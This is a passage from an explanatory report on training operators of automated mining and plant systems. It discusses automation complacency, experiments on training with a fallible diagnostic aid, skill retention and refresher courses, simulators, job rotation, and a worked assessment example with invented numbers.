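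Another objection is that people may take more risks once they trust a barrier. In *Functional safety and behavioural economics*, Lanwin and Patterson say that operators are growing more complacent as they become more comfortable with automation. They propose that engineers who design safety functions should also plan for predictable human biases. Their proposal is expert opinion. The clearest mining example of such complacency is still the driver who may have relied on an autonomous truck to stop.

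Automatic braking helps prevent collisions, but 7 of the 18 reported cases in which a vehicle entered a truck's path still ended in one. Trucks can't brake well on a ramp that is too wet, so someone still has to slow them or close the ramp before they reach it.

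## What can operator training achieve?

Even with barriers and better displays, people still have to catch some errors, and companies rely mostly on training to prepare them. One of the clearest tests of whether training works comes from the Berlin laboratory where students ran a simulated life-support plant with a fallible aid.

### A warning compared with experience

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised on ten faults with the aid. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

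Half of the students got only this warning, and the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it gave no alert during two of the ten. These students had to write down every fault, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit so that they knew what the aid had missed.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave the wrong cause for the 14th.

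| Result in the test | Warned only | Warned, and had met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second in time | 22% | 18% |
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were very small. Eleven students had encountered missed faults in training, so 18 per cent is two people. The warned group had 12 members, but neither 80 nor 22 per cent of 12 is a whole number, so the researchers apparently left some people out of those calculations. The 80 per cent is probably 8 out of 10. Even if the two left out had noticed the fault, the rate would still have been 67 per cent, so the training probably made a real difference, though the size of that difference is uncertain.

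By the second missed fault, the warned students had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore mainly let students learn that lesson during practice rather than during the test. This could be very valuable in a real plant, where the first fault an alarm misses might be an overflowing petrol tank.

Experience of missed faults did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis at the end. Students who followed it had opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, while those who caught it had opened 89 per cent. A trainer could therefore spot some of those at risk by watching how thoroughly they check correct advice. This would not identify everyone, since about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed.

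### Training for each kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. The students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the plant more often while the aid was silent.

| Failure met in training | Watching the plant while the aid is silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
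|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | Improved | No detectable change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No detectable change | Improved |

The students seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, so losing confidence in one did not make them doubt the other. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because a machine's functions can differ in reliability. But it also means training has to include failures of every important function.

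A fleet controller might need to practise with a truck that fails to detect a rock, a map that shows a windrow in the wrong place, and a stopped truck that is about to restart. A controller who has practised only with the missed rock may still trust the map completely. The Berlin experiments covered just two functions of one aid, so they can't show how finely people make such distinctions in a mine.

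Drivers in the pit need this training too. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend teaching everyone who works near autonomous machines about the machines' limitations, including physical ones, and having supervisors enforce the road rules. Training could include a replay of an autonomous truck sliding down a wet ramp, since drivers can't safely experience one failing to stop.

Deliberate failures can also make people too suspicious. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for some students, who later opened about a third more readings than the others. That much checking may be excessive if the real system misses one fault in a thousand and the operator has other work to do. Trainers should therefore tell people how often the real system fails, if they know, and check that trainees still accept good advice.

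### Does this contradict the 2010 review?

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

The Berlin results agree with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of the 11 students with the better training still missed each silent fault, and the warning alone did little to help people notice the first one. The results conflict with the review only if it means that training makes no useful difference. The first meaning is more likely, because Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both the review and the Berlin papers, and in the same year as the review, Reichenbach and colleagues, including Manzey, suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

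A more serious limitation is that students took the test in the same session as their training with the aid. In Reichenbach's experiment, the extra checking lasted about two hours after a failure. Neither result shows whether an operator would still check carefully six months after a course.

### How quickly unused skills fade

Newly learned manual skills can fade within weeks. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant that separates gas from water. They ran three studies of 80 students each and analysed results from 226 people.

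The basic start-up had 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a certain flow and waiting for a tank to reach a certain level. In the second study, students also had to choose between two endings depending on the temperature, and in the third study they had to run a second sequence at the same time. The students trained for two hours in the first week and started the plant again without help in the third week.

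In the second week, some students had no training and the others had a half-hour refresher. One group started the plant four times and could use the manual. Another started it once without help, as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. A third group did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant.

The table gives the average amount of purified gas, in litres, that students produced at their first attempt in the third week.

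| Refresher | Basic start-up | Choice of endings | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Computer exercises | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| One start-up as a test | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Four start-ups with the manual | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| *At the end of training* | *About 340* | *About 380* | *About 470* |

The last row averages the groups, except that the average for the basic start-up leaves out the group with computer exercises. That group's published figure is lower than the minimum output students needed to stay in the study.

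Students without a refresher lost between 75 and 95 per cent of their output. This somewhat exaggerates how much they forgot, because their output at the end of training was taken from the best of four attempts. Output also depends heavily on getting the whole sequence right, and some students produced nothing. Error rates are a steadier measure, and students without a refresher made 53 to 67 per cent of the possible mistakes, compared with 26 to 35 per cent among those who had practised four times.

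Practice produced the fewest mistakes in every study, but this does not show that practising is better than testing, because the practice group ran the plant four times and the test group only once. Repetition could explain the difference. With the choice of endings, the test group produced more gas, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that skills stay in memory but become harder to retrieve as people learn other things. This would explain why half an hour of practice can restore so much skill. They also cite earlier findings that running a procedure as a test preserves skill better than answering questions about it. A yearly written exam may therefore do less to maintain operators' skills than a test in which they run the procedure.

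The participants were novices with two hours of training, so a mine can't use the results to decide how often experienced operators need a refresher. A plant could find out by asking its operators to perform a start-up on a simulator, without preparation, after three, six and twelve months.

Some evidence comes from two field studies of short refresher training for people in the industry, reported in *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025). In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork skills in three sessions during their normal work. Participants rated both kinds of training well, but the samples were small, and the teamwork study's before-and-after comparison can't rule out other reasons for a change.

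Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025) note that aviation and shipping have well-established refresher training, while the chemical industry has no comparable standard. *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* ("Keeping skills through refreshers") reports the results of a German research project on this gap, for operators in chemical and pharmaceutical plants who rarely carry out non-routine tasks.

### Simulators, manual running and job rotation

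Suppose an operator sees four mill recommendations per shift and one in a thousand is dangerously wrong. The operator would meet a dangerous one about once every 250 shifts, which is more than a year of work for most people. A simulator can present several dangerous recommendations in an afternoon without endangering anyone if the trainee accepts them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider simulation promising for practising rare events and for assessing competence.

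However, a simulator is only as good as its model of the plant. One built from the same equations as the mill software will behave exactly as the software predicts, even where the real mill would not. Trainers would then have to add cases where the software's predictions are wrong, preferably from records of real failures.

Operators can also maintain their skills by running the process by hand at set times. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that losing manual skills matters only if someone will have to take over manually, so a mine first has to decide when that might happen. Dozer and loader operators already get regular practice because they drive each machine by remote control for part of its cycle. Fleet controllers don't drive trucks from the control room, but field staff drive the trucks they recover. Operators whose mills run under closed-loop control probably need scheduled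 practice most.

That practice would normally happen in calm conditions, with a colleague watching and the automatic cut-outs active. It would keep the operator familiar with how the mill responds but be poor preparation for a fault. Bainbridge argued that an operator taking over also needs to be less busy than average, so crews should practise passing the operator's other tasks to someone else as well as handing over the controls.

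In automated longwall coal mines, job rotation between the face and the surface control room also maintains skills. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, it keeps miners familiar with conditions underground and shares out the control room work, which is mentally demanding but sedentary. It also lets them hear the cutting heads and feel the machine vibrate, which they can't do from the surface. As mines automate more of the work, fewer underground jobs will remain for rotation.

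Rotation involves a trade-off that crews at Northparkes also faced. Some trained all their members to control the autonomous loaders, while others relied on specialists. Training everyone makes it easier to cover breaks and keeps more people familiar with both jobs, but each person gets less practice at the controls.

### What a fleet controller has to learn

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues expect automation to increase the training operators need. The left column of the table is based on what they think controllers should learn, and the examples come from problems described in earlier sections.

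| What to learn | Example for a truck fleet |
|---|---|
| The system's logic and hazards | A truck in exception mode can restart by itself |
| The reasons for safety procedures | Why a crew must suspend a truck before boarding it |
| What an override can do | Clearing an object may send a truck backwards into something the controller can't see |
| How to interpret what the system shows | Telling a sensible detour from a fault |
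| How to deal with surprises | Rain and a network failure at the same time |
| Emergency procedures, until they are almost automatic | Stopping the fleet when someone enters the autonomous zone on foot |

Knowing the reasons for a procedure can be as important as knowing its steps. The driver of BHP's runaway train, for example, had an instruction that gave no reason for moving the brake handle.

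Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend starting with a task analysis, in which trainers interview experts, read the procedures and watch people work. The course should then explain and demonstrate each skill, and let trainees practise it with feedback. They cite research suggesting that trainees remember more, and cope better with new situations, if trainers vary the tasks and give feedback less often. Trainees may perform worse during such a course, so performing well on the last day is weak evidence that they have learned the job.

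Operators of semi-autonomous dozers started with two machines and gradually worked up to four. A truck controller could start the same way, with part of the fleet, but only if a colleague was available to handle the rest.

Controllers also need more training when the system changes. Mines spend a lot of time testing software updates, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. If a mine doesn't know that its trucks now respond differently to an obstacle, it can't teach its controllers about the change.

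### One exercise, from preparation to assessment

Suppose a concentrator wants its operators to recognise bad advice from the mill software. All the numbers in this exercise are invented.

The trainer starts with a task analysis and chooses two failures. In one, the software recommends a feed rate based on old ore data. In the other, a sensor sticks, so no alarm sounds as the mill overfills. The trainer also includes good recommendations that look wrong, such as a much higher feed rate for soft ore. Staff at Bagdad resisted advice like this that turned out to be right.

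The instructor explains how the software works and demonstrates each failure. Trainees learn to check the age of the ore data and to compare mill power with filling. They then work through two silent faults and 30 recommendations, six of which are wrong. The instructor shuffles the order, gives feedback after every ten recommendations, and tells trainees that failures are much rarer in the real plant.

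The assessment takes place a week later and uses different ore types and a different faulty sensor. It includes 50 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and five silent faults. At three minutes per recommendation, it takes two and a half hours.

| | Trainee A | Trainee B | Trainee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 40) | 38 | 12 | 37 |
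| Silent faults noticed (of 5) | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A single score for the recommendations would be misleading. Trainee A would come top with 47 of 50 right, despite missing four of the five silent faults, and someone who accepted every recommendation without looking would get 80 per cent. Separate scores show that Trainee A should practise watching the plant while the software is silent, rather than repeat the whole course.

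Trainee B caught every error but also rejected 28 of the 40 correct recommendations. Suppose the real software gives 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the trainees behave as they did in the test. Trainee B would follow no wrong recommendations and reject 686 correct ones, while Trainee C would follow four wrong ones and reject about 74 correct ones. Trainee B would reject about 150 more correct recommendations than Trainee C for each additional error avoided. That might be acceptable for a decision that could kill someone, but probably not for a mill setting protected by separate cut-outs.

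The plant also has to set a pass mark. If operators must catch at least 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations, one who catches 70 per cent of errors in the long run has a 38 per cent chance of passing. Requiring a pass in two separate tests cuts this to 15 per cent, while an operator who catches 90 per cent would still pass both 86 per cent of the time. The second test could take place several months later, without a warm-up, because an operator would not get one before a real emergency.

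If most trainees miss the same error, the plant should check whether the screen design is causing it before blaming the course. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also want designers to be told about the problems trainers find, since moving the age of the ore data next to the recommendation may be cheaper than teaching every new operator to look for it.

A good test result doesn't prove that an operator will be as careful at work. Trainees know that a test will contain errors, whereas an operator on a quiet night may have seen only good advice for months. A plant could partly check this by comparing how many relevant readings operators open in the simulator and on an ordinary shift.

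### Finding time to train

Evans reported that in September 2026 Australian mines were still retraining workers for autonomous fleets. Retraining a truck driver once is easier than regularly taking an experienced controller off shift for refresher training.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe how the rapid spread of autonomous trucks left mines short of controllers. The remaining controllers had more work, and some burned out, which made the shortage worse. The shortage also made it hard to release people for training. The control rooms Chirgwin studied often couldn't cover even a break, and a control room that short of staff can't easily spare someone for a day in a simulator.

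Training takes fairly little time if a mine plans for it. In an invented example, 12 controllers who each train for four shifts a year need cover for 48 shifts. If a controller works about 160 shifts a year, that cover is less than a third of one extra person's work. But a mine with two vacancies is already short of 320 shifts, so it will be tempted to cancel the training first. A reliable count of unfilled controller jobs in 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, so it is difficult to say how many mines are in this position.
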